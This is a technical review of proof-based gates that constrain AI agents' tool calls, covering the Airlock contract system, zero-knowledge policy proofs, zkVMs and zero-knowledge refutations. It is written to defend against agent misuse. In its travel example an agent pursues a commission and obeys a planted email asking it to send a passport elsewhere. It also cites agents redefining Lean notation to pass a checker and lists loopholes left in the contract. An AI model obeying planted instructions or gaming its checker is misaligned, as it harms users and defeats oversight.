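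The agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so its agent first tries to book a night there for 260 euros. The hotel has no rating. In the booking tool's model, the booking could succeed, which would put a hotel without the required rating among the bookings. The obligation is therefore false, and the Airlock refuses the call. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. Asking again returns the same recorded 5.

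The Hotel Aurora has a rating of 8, and the agent tries to book it for 900 euros. The agent's proof covers each possible reply. If the hotel declines, the bookings don't change. If it accepts, spending is at most 900 euros and the new hotel is rated highly enough.

Later the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, that asks it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. When the agent tries to comply, the Airlock refuses again, because under the model of the sending tool this would add the address to the passport's recipients and break the second clause. The agent can't copy the passport into an ordinary message either, because it never sees the contents.

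The agent also claims its payment too early. The settlement tool's precondition is the contract's goal, which is to have confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. The agent cannot prove this while the visa is pending. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent can prove it, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family for approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the control step terminates the contract and refunds the escrow.

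The Airlock stops both harmful calls without detecting the commission or the planted instruction. However, the agent can still favour any partner hotel with a rating of 7 and a price within the budget. It could also commit 1,900 euros to two nights and leave too little for the third. Every clause would hold and the family would get its escrow back, but the contract as summarised in the paper does not specify who pays for the two nights. Proving one call at a time lets the agent change its plan as it learns more but, unlike verifying a whole plan, does not check whether the agent can still finish the task.

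### What the theorems guarantee

The central theorem is that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, including while a tool is running, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The argument is by induction. The control step starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every later operation passes only through such states. The agent's proof establishes this for a tool call, and a certificate that the Airlock checks before starting establishes it for the control step.

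A second theorem establishes that a contract in the paper's standard form ends in at most one of three ways. It is void if the conditions for starting were not met, settled if the goal held when settlement began, or terminated if the control step found a reason to end it. Further theorems extend the guarantees from the records to the world and to every possible agent, and show that a contract with a deadline begins settlement or termination by then. They do not guarantee that an honest agent can finish its work or that a payment service completes the final transfer.

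The results depend on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What must be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements | An error in the checker lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | Each tool model includes every state the tool can pass through | A price rises faster than the model allows |
| Control | The control step starts the contract within its clauses and keeps it there | It waits too long and the deadline passes |
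| Execution | The Airlock runs exactly the call it checked, and only once | Someone changes the amount after the check |
| Fidelity | The records remain a true description of the world | A provider charges more than the agreed limit |
| Adequacy | If the records are true and satisfy the clauses, the world is safe | The contract lacks a necessary clause |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own access to the account |

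The central theorem depends on the first four, and safety in the world also depends on fidelity and adequacy. Isolation makes the guarantee independent of which agent is running. Without it, the tool models would have to include everything the agent might do by other routes. If the agent could break a clause by one of those routes during any call, it could never prove a call safe.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published the definitions and proofs in Lean 4, so a program has checked that the formalised results follow from their assumptions. The paper describes this work in one short paragraph, and only the code repository lists the formalised results. The Lean proofs can't establish that the assumptions hold for a particular bank or hotel.

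### Keeping the contract and being safe in the world

A record can show spending within budget while the provider charges an extra fee. The paper's payment ledger shows what it takes to rule this out. For each payment j, let rⱼ be the limit in the Airlock's ledger, uⱼ the limit the provider has issued, and aⱼ the amount it has actually charged. Fidelity requires

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

for every payment at every moment. The sum of the charges is then at most the sum of the ledger's limits, which the contract's clause keeps within the budget.

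These inequalities hold under two conditions. First, the Airlock must record each payment's limit before asking the provider to issue the payment, and must never lower or remove an entry. If it recorded spending only when receipts arrived, the total would omit payments in progress. Second, the provider must never charge more than the limit, including fees and repeated attempts. The parties can verify the Airlock's code, but they have to rely on another company, the provider, to meet the second condition. If the provider allows small overcharges, the ledger must include the amount allowed.

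Authenticating a hotel confirmation shows that the booking service sent it, but not that the hotel will hold the room. The paper's model treats the confirmation as a promise with a stated expiry date. The goal is achieved in reality only if the hotel keeps that promise and settlement begins before it expires.

Ciliberto and colleagues propose packaging tools, models and proofs in reusable modules, so that each contract doesn't start from scratch. Combining a payment module with a booking module requires checking that neither module causes changes that the other's model rules out. For example, a merchant may charge an earlier payment while a booking is under way. For each condition that remains, the parties record whether they have proved it, made someone responsible for it, reduced the risk through measures such as testing, or accepted the risk.

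Adequacy can be proved once someone has defined safety mathematically. In the ledger, the proof is by addition. The parties have to judge whether the definition matches what they want. For example, a contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match.

Clauses that depend on an expert have a similar limit. The proof for the Hotel Aurora shows that its recorded rating is at least 7, but not that the hotel is good. A stranger's text can still influence the outcome through the expert, for example if an owner writes a description designed to impress the model. Recording the verdict stops the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a better one. The contract must also specify which evidence the expert sees and when new evidence justifies another rating. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing experts on borderline and adversarial cases before appointing them.

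### Comparison with a solver at the gate

The evidence for proof-carrying contracts is so far mathematical. Ciliberto and colleagues report no experiments with agents, and their travel session is an illustration with schematic proofs. They leave open whether people can write such contracts correctly and whether agents can find the proofs in time and complete the work at an acceptable cost. LeanGuard's tests give some reason for caution, since its agents failed to recover from most refusals even when the refusals came with reasons.

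When the gate uses a solver, the operator runs the search and sets the time limit. In the Airlock, the agent's side searches for the proof and can use any method, including a separate model trained to write proofs. The Airlock checks each proof in its own process and drops any unfinished check when a new request arrives, so an enormous proof doesn't interrupt control.

Whether the gate runs a solver or checks a proof from the agent, it refuses a valid action if nobody finds the proof in time. An agent that supplies its own proofs can try a stronger prover, or change the action to something easier to prove. But a solver can often return a counterexample, while a checker's rejection shows only that the proof failed, not that the request is invalid. Failure can also cost the agent's owner money. If the travel agency had done all the work but its agent couldn't prove the goal before the deadline,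 the family would get the escrow back.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their obligation is the most permissive safe test for a given view and set of tool models. They contrast it with a rule that caps each of the three nights at 600 euros, which keeps within the budget of 2,000 but refuses a night at 900 followed by two at 500, although the total is affordable. The comparison favours their system, because a gate that keeps a running total, as the payment rule does, would allow all three bookings without any proof. The illustrated proof for the Hotel Aurora even ends with Lean's command `decide`, which settles a statement by running a decision procedure. Proofs from the agent are more useful when no such procedure exists, for instance if a clause concerns every possible run of a program the agent has written. The paper doesn't work out a contract of that kind.

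A proof checker can be much smaller than a solver. The simplest version of Necula's checker is only a couple of pages of code. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system for proof-carrying code in which the trusted part, including the logic and the definition of safety, is under 2,700 lines. Lean also confines proof checking to a small kernel. According to Lean (2026), independent kernels exist in several programming languages, and disagreements between them expose errors that a single kernel would miss. If a gate requires several kernels to accept the same proof, one sound kernel is enough to stop an invalid proof, provided the gate combines their answers correctly.

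Even a perfect kernel is no help if it checks the wrong statement. Lean lets users define their own notation, so a submitted file could redefine the obligation's symbols to mean "true" and then prove that. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited changes of notation in a Lean submission system. The Airlock should therefore build the obligation in the kernel's language, from definitions the agent can't alter. *SafeVerify*, a script listed in Lean's package index, Reservoir, compares submitted proofs with a given specification and guards against added axioms and manipulation of the Lean environment.

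Besides the kernel, the parties must trust the Airlock's sandbox, its control step and the code of every tool to work correctly. A solver-based gate has comparable components. Both parties can read the Airlock's log of accepted requests and their proofs. To verify those decisions, an outsider would have to see the contract and the records, then recheck every proof.

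## Turning a policy check into a succinct proof

A succinct proof would save an outsider from rechecking each of the Airlock's decisions. But the systems that produce such proofs accept only equations between numbers, so someone must first turn the policy check into equations, a step cryptographers call *arithmetisation*. A compiler can translate the policy itself, or the operator can run an ordinary policy program on a virtual machine that already has equations for each of its instructions.

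### A policy as sums and products

Gabbay gives a translation short enough to work through by hand. It turns each condition into a number that is zero if the condition holds and positive if it doesn't.

| Condition | Number | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| x = y | (x − y)² | Zero only if x and y are equal |
| A and B | A + B | Numbers that are never negative add up to zero only if each is zero |
| A or B | A × B | A product is zero if at least one factor is zero |
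| x < y | 0 if true, 1 if false | By definition |
| A for every row of a table | The sum of A over all rows | As for "and" |

The square in the first row keeps errors from cancelling. Without it, a difference of 5 in one condition and −5 in another would add up to zero, and the policy would appear to hold.

Suppose the purchasing agent has spent 800 euros today and wants to pay a listed supplier 600. The supplier list and the daily limit contribute 0 each, because both conditions hold. The condition a ≤ 500 fails and contributes 1. Approval becomes the equation m = 1, where m is 1 for an approved payment and 0 otherwise, so its number is (m − 1)². The condition a ≥ 1 holds as well and would only add another 0, so it is left out here:

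- without approval: 0 + 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and the gate refuses the payment
- with approval: 0 + 0 + 1 × 0 = 0, and the gate accepts it

The size of a positive result does not matter. If the agent had already spent 1,000 euros, the unapproved payment would also break the daily limit and score 2, but the gate would refuse it either way.

The translation also covers calculations with many steps. Gabbay's example is raising a number to a power. To show that 2² = 4, the prover supplies a table with one column for each step (2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4). Each column after the first points to the one it follows from. A table with only the last column fails the check because the step before it is missing, even though 2² = 4 is true. A day's ledger has the same structure, since each total is the previous total plus one payment. A prover could therefore derive the total from the individual payments, not just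 assert it.

An agent would attach the resulting proof to its request as part of a certificate, which contains:

- an identifier for the policy and for the version of the compiler that translated it
- the proposed action
- the public data needed to check the action
- the approved verification key and a hash of the proof system's parameters
- the cryptographic proof

The proof shows that some witness w satisfies R(pub, w) = 0, where R is the equation compiled from the policy and the action, and pub is the public data. If the public data include commitments, the prover must also show that it knows w. The recipient needs its own record of the approved policy and key, because otherwise an agent could send a valid proof about a looser policy.

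Gabbay's paper is a proposal that leaves benchmarks to future work and simplifies some of the mathematics for clarity. Its rule for "less than" just returns 0 or 1, and this function is not a polynomial, so a real compiler needs another method. Many proof systems calculate in a finite field, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime p. Nonzero squares can then add up to zero, as 1² + 2² = 5 does when p = 5. A compiler for such a system can avoid this by keeping the conditions as separate equations. Gabbay also names Zinc, a proof system that works with integers, as a possible target.

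### How a circuit enforces "at most"

In a finite field, "at most" has no direct meaning because the numbers wrap around at a prime p. For example, 500 − 600 equals p − 100, which has 77 digits for a common choice of p. A circuit therefore uses a *range check* to show that the limit minus the value is a small non-negative number.

Suppose the agent has spent 1,000 euros and wants to pay 400. The circuit computes

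500 − 400 = 100 and 1500 − (1000 + 400) = 100

For each difference, the prover supplies 16 bits, b₀ to b₁₅, and the circuit checks that

bᵢ × (bᵢ − 1) = 0 for every bit, and b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 32768b₁₅ = 100

The first equation holds only if the bit is 0 or 1. The second holds for the right choice of bits, since 100 = 64 + 32 + 4. For an unapproved payment of 600 euros, the bits would have to encode p − 100, but 16 bits can encode at most 65,535.

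An approved payment may exceed 500 euros, so the circuit must account for approval. It can check that 500 + 1000m − a fits in 16 bits, where a is the amount in euros and m is 1 if the payment is approved and 0 otherwise. For a payment of 600 euros, the result is −100 without approval, which fails, and 900 with it, which passes. Approval therefore raises the limit for one payment to 1,500 euros. The daily limit already rules out larger payments, provided that the ledger's total isn't negative.

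The amount also needs a range check. If the circuit checked only the differences, a payment of −100 euros would pass, because 500 − (−100) = 600 fits in 16 bits. The circuit therefore enforces the rule's condition a ≥ 1 by checking that a − 1 fits in 16 bits.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. One agent proves to another that a private value v, such as the size of a client's order, is no greater than a public cap. The prover sends a commitment C = vG + rH, where G and H are fixed points on an elliptic curve and r is a random number that hides v. The verifier computes cap·G − C, a commitment to cap − v, so the prover can't substitute a different number. The prover then uses a proof system called Bulletproofs to show that both v and cap − v lie in the allowed range.

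On one virtual processor, a 16-bit range proof took 3.3 milliseconds to produce and 0.62 to verify, and was 544 bytes long. A payment rule that counts in cents needs more bits, because 150,000 exceeds 65,535, the largest 16-bit value. A 32-bit proof took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.02 to verify, and was 608 bytes long. The paper's abstract gives the 32-bit figures for a complete threshold check, but its table lists them for a single range statement, and a threshold check needs two. A complete check therefore probably takes up to twice as long, which is still only about 12 milliseconds to prove and 2 to verify.

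Most policies contain more than numerical limits, and the other parts take more work to prove. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) gives figures for a circuit that checks financial transactions. The basic circuit, including a signature check, has 8,757 constraints (separate equations). Adding a 64-bit threshold takes only 68 more, but proving that a party is not on a blacklist takes another 10,923.

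The blacklist is stored as a *Merkle tree*. A program hashes the entries in pairs, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the tree, a prover needs only the hashes along one path to the root, about ten for a list of 1,000 suppliers. Proving that an entry is absent takes two paths, so the payment rule's supplier check, which needs only one, would probably take about half as much computation.

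Some rules can't be written as equations. Gopalakrishna gives the example of whether a message is appropriate for a client. If a language model has to judge that, the system can record the judgement but can't prove that it is right.

### Why the proof can be short

A list of 20,000 equations would be of little use to an outsider who had to check each one. Nainwal, Kamble and Awathare (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs*, explain how proof systems avoid this. In the family that includes Groth16, a widely used system, every constraint has the form A × B = C. The prover builds three polynomials A(x), B(x) and C(x) whose values at successive points are the numbers in successive constraints. Let Z(x) be a known polynomial that is zero at all those points. The constraints all hold exactly when some polynomial H(x) satisfies

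A(x) × B(x) − C(x) = H(x) × Z(x)

The verifier tests this equation at a single point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at most at d points. When the degree is 40,000 and the number of possible points is 77 digits long, a false claim has almost no chance of passing, provided the prover couldn't predict the point.

Groth16 fixes the point in an advance setup and publishes it only in an encoded form that allows calculation without revealing it. Anyone who knows the point can forge proofs, so several parties usually run the setup together, and nobody learns the point unless all of them collude.

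A *STARK*, a proof built from hash functions, needs no such secret. The prover commits to a large table of values by hashing them, and the resulting hash determines which values the prover must reveal. Changing the table changes which values must be revealed, so a dishonest prover can't tailor the table to that selection.

### Running the policy on a virtual machine

Someone has to write and check a circuit for every policy, and this is slow work if the policy involves matching text or reading identity tokens. A zkVM needs only one circuit, which encodes a processor. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes how a program runs on the virtual processor, the machine records every instruction and memory access, and a prover turns this record into a proof. According to *Unaligned Incentives* (2025), the record is a table with one row per clock cycle, so proving takes more computation as the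 number of cycles grows. The circuit's constraints require each row to follow from earlier ones by the processor's rules.

An operator could in principle compile its existing policy engine for a zkVM, so that the gate and the proof use the same source code. The proof would not reveal errors introduced by the compiler, because it covers the machine code and not the source. Despite the name, some zkVMs produce succinct proofs that aren't zero-knowledge, so an operator that wants to keep data secret has to check which kind it is using.

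The convenient approach is slow. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) used the zkVM RISC Zero to prove that a compiler had translated 200 random programs correctly. The median time was 0.0092 seconds without a proof and 78.91 seconds with one, more than 8,000 times as long.

### Prezta

*Prezta* (Wei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) uses a zkVM for authorisation, though it was designed for industrial equipment rather than AI agents. A relay in an electrical substation may stay in service for decades and have too little computing power to evaluate a modern access policy. Operators therefore install a gateway at each site to make the decisions, and they have to keep every gateway patched and running. Prezta removes the gateways by having the client that wants access evaluate the policy on its own computer and send the device a proof of the result.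 Like an AI agent that has to justify its payments to a bank, the client has to convince a party that doesn't trust it.

The process has three steps:

1. The policy's author writes it in XACML, an established authorisation language. A compiler translates it into the programming language Rust and then into machine code. The author signs a short commitment to this code, called the image ID, and the device stores it.
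2. The client runs the code on its request, the current time and an identity token signed by a login service. The program checks the token's signature and evaluates the policy, and RISC Zero produces a proof of the run.
3. The device verifies the proof against the image ID. It also compares the public inputs, such as the time and the requested resource, with what it can observe itself.

Without the comparison in the last step, a client could give a false time to make the policy permit its request. A bank could use the same kind of comparison to check the amount of a payment, but not the day's total.

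Wei and colleagues tested Prezta on XACML's standard conformance tests. Their compiler supported 323 of the 389 cases and gave the correct decision for all of them. On a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors, generating each proof took about 14 or 28 seconds. The times fall into two groups because RISC Zero rounds the number of cycles up to a power of two, in these cases 131,072 or 262,144. Verification took 14 to 15.5 milliseconds, and the proofs were 238 to 250 kilobytes.

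Much of that time was not spent on the policy itself. An empty program already took 3.8 seconds, and checking the RSA signature on the identity token added substantially more. Without the signature check, 88.6 per cent of the policies took only about 7 seconds. In such a proof, checking the signature on a manager's approval would take much longer than the payment rule's few comparisons.

These figures depend on careful engineering. For the most demanding policy, a straightforward version took nearly 22 minutes. Using the zkVM's built-in instructions for signature arithmetic cut this to 176 seconds, and preparing the policy's text patterns in advance cut it to 27.3 seconds.

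Wei and colleagues consider verification fast enough for devices with limited resources, but they measured it on the same cloud machine that produced the proofs, so a small industrial controller would probably take longer. A 250-kilobyte proof may also take too long to send over a slow connection. The client could instead send a 256-byte Groth16 proof that the original proof is valid, though producing it adds to the proving time.

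Changing the policy requires about two seconds of compilation and a new signed image ID, but no change to the device's software. The old image ID has to expire, or clients could keep proving that they comply with a policy the operator has withdrawn. Wei and colleagues suggest expiry dates, or a service that signs statements about whether a policy is still in force. The policy program would check those statements itself.

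A client with a slow computer can have a server generate the proof. The server can't forge an authorisation for a request that the policy forbids, but it learns what the client is trying to do. It could also misuse the client's identity token, unless the client obtains one that is valid for only one request.

### Comparing the proof systems

The published measurements come from different tasks and machines, so they support only rough comparisons. Nainwal and colleagues report that a Groth16-type system took 55 milliseconds to produce a 0.6-kilobyte proof, while a STARK took 3,809 milliseconds to produce a 69-kilobyte proof. But the Groth16-type system proved knowledge of a number x for which x³ + x + 5 = 35, whereas the STARK proved a calculation with more than 1,000 steps. Both were small teaching implementations. The reported 68-fold difference in speed is therefore weak evidence of how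 the two would compare on policy checks, although the difference in proof size is consistent with the figures from Prezta.

More relevant figures for Groth16 come from *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi*, whose transaction circuits took 1.05 to 1.41 seconds to prove on a laptop. A simpler compliance check, in *Privacy-Preserving Compliance on Public Ledgers via Selective Disclosure Authorization Schemes* (2026), took 42 milliseconds to prepare the witness and 142 milliseconds to construct the proof. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also use Groth16 in their authorisation prototype.

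Prezta's results are not unusual for zkVMs. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) projects that a proof about an image watermark would take 17 seconds with SP1, a competitor of RISC Zero.

| | Groth16 circuit | Bulletproofs | STARK | zkVM (RISC Zero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret setup | Yes, for each circuit | No | No | No, unless wrapped in Groth16 |
| Proof size | 256 to about 800 bytes, depending on the format | 544 bytes for a 16-bit range | 69 KB in a small test | 238–250 KB, or 256 bytes if wrapped |
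| Proving time | 0.14–1.4 seconds | 3.3 milliseconds for a 16-bit range | 3.8 seconds in a small test | 14 or 28 seconds |
| New kind of condition | New circuit and new setup | New proof statement | New constraints | New program and image ID |
| Resists known quantum attacks | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless wrapped |

Some policy changes don't require a new circuit. If the limit of 500 euros and the root of the supplier list are public inputs, the company can change either one and keep the circuit. The verifier then has to check that the proof uses the current values. Adding a condition to a Groth16 circuit requires another setup. *SNARKChain* (2025) explains that even the keys for circuits f, g and "f and g" share no structure.

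PLONK, a related system, avoids this by using one setup for many circuits. In *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi*, however, it took 13 to 17 times as long as Groth16 to prove the same transactions. Faster versions of PLONK exist, so the gap is partly due to the software used. For a policy that changes every week, a zkVM may still be the better choice, because updating the policy requires neither a new circuit nor a new setup.

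Someone with a large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that Groth16 and Bulletproofs rely on, and then forge proofs. This wouldn't affect a payment the bank has already made, but stored proofs would lose their value as evidence in an audit. RISC Zero's own proofs would remain secure because they rely on hash functions, but Prezta as a whole would not, since its identity tokens carry RSA signatures. Wei and colleagues point out that both the tokens and the policies would need new kinds of signature.

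### Batches and recursive proofs

One proof can cover several requests. Gopalakrishna combined sixteen 64-bit range statements into a proof of 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 bytes for sixteen separate proofs. Verification time fell from 28.5 to 13.7 milliseconds. But producing the combined proof took about 173 milliseconds, close to the total for sixteen separate proofs.

A *recursive proof* shows that other proofs are valid. Verifying a proof is a computation, so a circuit can perform it. As *Towards Cost-Effective ZK-Rollups* (2025) explains, this allows one proof to replace many. In a chain, each recursive proof verifies the previous one and covers another batch of requests. This would suit the payment rule, since each batch could pass the day's total to the next.

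The final proof in such a chain must also show the total the chain started from. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) discusses this problem for blockchains, where the final proof may show only the public data of the last batch. The purchasing agent could exploit the same flaw by starting a new chain from a total of zero after spending 1,200 euros. To prevent this, every proof in the chain has to pass on the starting total as a public value. The prover also has to build the chain in order, so using more machines doesn't speed it up. If the batches don't depend on each other's proofs, several machines can prove them at the same time and merge the results.

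Recursion adds a fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only for large batches. *ZK-AMS* (2026) shows this for a system that admits anonymous users to online platforms. Settling a batch on the blockchain costs about 934,000 gas, the unit used to calculate transaction fees, regardless of the number of users. Each user's share falls from 467,000 gas in a batch of two to about 3,600 in a batch of 256.

Combining proofs without compressing them saves much less verification time. In *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), which used RISC Zero, verification took 0.04 seconds for a process with one activity and 0.73 seconds for a combined proof covering 30 activities.

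Batching also delays the proof. If the bank has to see a proof before it pays, every payment must wait until the proof of the whole batch is ready. That may be acceptable for supplier invoices, which many companies pay in a single run at the end of the day. If the tool acts before the proof is ready, the proof can expose a forbidden action but can't prevent it.

### How often an agent can afford a proof

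At 14 or 28 seconds per proof, one machine like the one in Prezta's tests can handle roughly 3,000 to 6,000 requests a day. A purchasing agent that makes 30 payments a day would need at most 14 minutes of computing. If the machine rents for one euro an hour, each proof costs less than a cent, which is negligible for such an agent. A delay of half a minute hardly matters to a supplier.

The delay matters to an agent that calls a tool every few seconds. Gopalakrishna suggests allowing 10 to 50 milliseconds for a tool call in a real-time loop, and 100 milliseconds to one second when one agent hands work to another. By that standard, range proofs are fast enough for every call, and the simpler Groth16 circuit is fast enough for a handover. The larger transaction circuits, at 40 to 60 proofs a minute per laptop, would slightly exceed the handover limit, but would probably still be usable for an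 agent whose model already takes several seconds per step. A zkVM would make the same agent several times slower. An operator could prove more requests at once by adding machines, but each request would still have to wait for its own proof.

An operator can reserve individual proofs for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and let the gate evaluate the policy directly for the rest. If outsiders also need evidence about routine calls, a batch proof at the end of each day may be enough.

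These times are for proving the policy check, not the model's reasoning. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter language model, which would be far too slow for an agent at work. The proofs also cover only the requests an agent actually makes. To convince an outsider that a secret policy never permits a certain kind of payment, the operator has to prove a solver's result.

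## Proving a solver's result in zero knowledge

Before opening an account for the purchasing agent, the bank may want to know that the agent can never spend more than 1,500 euros in a day. The company is willing to promise this but doesn't want to show the bank its policy.

### One payment and all payments

For a proof about a single payment, the witness is one set of values that makes the formula true. The bank's question is about every payment the policy permits. The limit holds if

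Permit(s, t, a, m) ∧ t + a > 1500

has no solution, and no set of values can demonstrate that. The company needs a *refutation*, a derivation that starts from the formula and ends in a contradiction. Many solvers can output one when they answer "unsatisfiable". Here it is very short. The rule requires t + a ≤ 1500, and in whole euros the query requires t + a ≥ 1501. Together they give 1501 ≤ 1500, which is false.

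Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022) note in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* that the length of a refutation can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the formula, although solvers often find short refutations for practical problems.

To keep the refutation secret, the company commits to every line. It then proves in zero knowledge that each line follows from earlier ones and that the last line is a contradiction. This takes far more work than a proof about one payment, but the company needs to do it only once per policy version.

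### How ZKUNSAT checks a hidden refutation

Luo and colleagues built ZKUNSAT, the first practical protocol of this kind. It works on Boolean formulas, whose variables are either true or false, written as a list of *clauses*. Each clause joins variables or their negations (*literals*) with "or", and every clause must hold for the formula to be true. The only rule of inference is *resolution*, which derives "A or B" from "A or p" and "B or not p".

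The earlier claim that the payment rule never permits more than 500 euros without a manager has a refutation of this form. Let b mean that the payment is above 500 euros. The rule then contains the clause ¬b ∨ m, and the query adds the clauses b and ¬m. Two steps are enough:

1. ¬b ∨ m and b give m.
2. m and ¬m give the empty clause, which is false.

ZKUNSAT assigns each literal a number and turns each clause into a polynomial that is zero exactly at the numbers of its literals. If n(m) is the number for m and n(b) the number for b, the clause m becomes X − n(m). A resolution step is valid if each premise contains only literals from the conclusion, plus the one that the step cancels. For the premise b in step 1, the prover shows this by supplying a polynomial W for which

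(X − n(b)) × W(X) = (X − n(m)) × (X − n(b))

Here W(X) = X − n(m). The verifier tests such equations at a random point, as in other proof systems, and sees only commitments to the polynomials. Another check ensures that each step cancels exactly one variable. Without it, a prover could wrongly derive a contradiction from p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ ¬q by cancelling both variables at once, although both clauses are true when exactly one of p and q is true.

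The prover stores the committed clauses in a table and retrieves each step's premises without revealing which clauses they are. The verifier learns the number of steps and the *width*, which is the number of literals in the longest clause. Running time grows in proportion to both.

In tests on Linux and Windows device drivers, Luo and colleagues proved in under five minutes that particular errors could not occur within a limited number of loop repetitions. A refutation with 481,000 steps and a width of 198 took 32 minutes. Another refutation had only 64,000 steps but took just over three hours because its width was 2,887. The largest refutation, with 600,000 steps and a width of 1,047, exhausted the machine's 64 gigabytes of memory.

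These proofs are not succinct. For a refutation of 2,000 steps with a width of 450, the two parties exchanged about 200 megabytes. Both parties also have to be online at the same time. The bank can't use the transcript to convince an auditor, because the exchange is zero-knowledge and the bank could have made it up by itself. The auditor would have to repeat the protocol with the company.

### Saving memory with chains of fixed length

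Solvers usually write refutations in chains, where one line resolves a clause with several others in turn and records only the final result. ZKUNSAT needs every intermediate clause written out, so a chain of 20 steps puts 20 clauses in the table. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main reason the protocol runs out of memory.

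Karthikeyan and colleagues give every chain the same length k. They split longer chains and pad shorter ones by resolving a clause with itself, which leaves the clause unchanged. Keeping the original chains would save memory, but it would reveal their lengths and therefore something about the refutation. With k = 16, the chain of 20 steps becomes two chains, so the verifier checks 32 steps, but the table holds only two new clauses.

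They tested this on 510 refutations of problems from a 2002 solver competition, with 32 gigabytes of memory for each party and a time limit of about seven hours:

| Chain length k | Proved | Ran out of memory | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original ZKUNSAT) | 220 | 290 | 0 |
| 3 | 276 | 234 | 0 |
| 5 | 317 | 193 | 0 |
| 16 | 357 | 146 | 7 |
| 32 | 339 | 121 | 50 |

At k = 16, the protocol proved 62 per cent more cases than the original, and it needed less than a quarter of the memory to match the original's 220 cases. The prover has to choose k without looking at the refutation and must not repeat the proof with other values of k, because the combined results could reveal the original chain lengths. Karthikeyan and colleagues chose problems from 2002 because modern competition problems tend to produce larger refutations, so the success rate on those would be lower.

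*Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) extends ZKUNSAT to formulas containing "for all" and "there exists". It also describes a faster variant that groups clauses of similar width, which improves running time by about 50 per cent but reveals some information about the widths. Another system, ZK-ProVer, uses STARKs, so the parties don't have to be online together. Karthikeyan and colleagues report that it greatly reduces the verifier's work but in some tests needed ten times as much prover memory as ZKUNSAT.

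### From Boolean formulas to arithmetic and Lean theorems

To use ZKUNSAT for the daily limit, the company would first have to translate every sum and comparison into formulas about individual bits. *ZKSMT* (Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by checking the refutations of SMT solvers directly. The system resembles a small virtual machine whose instructions are rules of inference. At each step it fetches a rule and its premises and checks that the conclusion follows.

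ZKSMT covers Boolean logic, linear arithmetic on whole numbers, and equality with *uninterpreted functions*, about which the solver knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. One of the arithmetic rules uses Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution in fractions, the lemma guarantees that they can be multiplied by suitable non-negative numbers and added to give a contradiction. The refutation of the daily-limit query uses this rule with both multipliers equal to 1.

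Luick and colleagues tested ZKSMT on formulas from Boogie, a tool for verifying programs. Most took a few seconds, and the longest took 39 seconds. A 200,000-step refutation from another collection took about three hours, and larger ones exhausted 128 gigabytes of memory. ZKSMT can hide the formula as well as the refutation, but the verifier still learns the number of steps and how often each rule occurs. If arithmetic rules occur, the verifier might guess that the policy contains numerical limits.

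The company could instead run an ordinary refutation checker on a zkVM. In Luick and colleagues' comparison, the zkVM took 1 hour 51 minutes and about 183,000 cycles to prove a six-step refutation, while ZKSMT took two seconds. In Prezta's tests, RISC Zero proved runs of up to 262,144 cycles in about 28 seconds. A cycle is not the same amount of work on both machines, but a newer zkVM would probably reduce ZKSMT's speed advantage on this example from a factor of thousands to roughly ten or twenty. Another advantage of the zkVM is that the bank could keep its proof and show it to others.

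A third system, zkPi, proves knowledge of a proof written for a proof assistant, mainly Lean. Luick and colleagues explain that such proofs can use induction and complex data types, which ZKSMT does not support. zkPi would therefore suit claims about runs of any length, but someone must first write the Lean proof.

### Model checking a secret system

The daily-limit query covers one payment at a time and takes the ledger's total as given. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) prove properties of every possible run of a system that changes from step to step. The prover commits to the system and keeps it secret. The property and a certificate showing why it holds are public.

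Suppose the system is the company's payment workflow, and the property is that the day's total never exceeds 1,500 euros. The certificate could mark totals up to 1,500 as safe. In the *explicit-state* scheme, both parties list every conceivable step that would contradict the certificate, such as a jump from 1,400 to 1,800. The company has committed to a polynomial that equals 1 for each step its system can take and 0 for all others. It proves that this polynomial is 0 for every step on the list, and does the same for the starting states.

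Other properties require that something eventually happens. For these, the certificate assigns each state a number that can never rise and must fall whenever the unwanted behaviour continues. The number cannot fall forever, so the behaviour must stop. Berrang and colleagues use this to prove that a network connection protocol doesn't wait forever for a reply.

The *symbolic* scheme describes the system by linear inequalities over whole numbers instead of listing its states. It turns each way the certificate could fail into a set of inequalities, some secret and some public, that must have no solution. For the daily limit, the secret inequality would be t + a ≤ 1500 and the public one −t − a ≤ −1501. Adding them gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1. The company proves that it knows multipliers that lead to such a contradiction, without revealing the multipliers or the secret inequality. The scheme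 accepts only whole-number multipliers within a fixed range, so it can fail to prove some true properties.

The tests covered network protocols and a scheduler that shares a processor among several programs. The numbers of states here are approximate:

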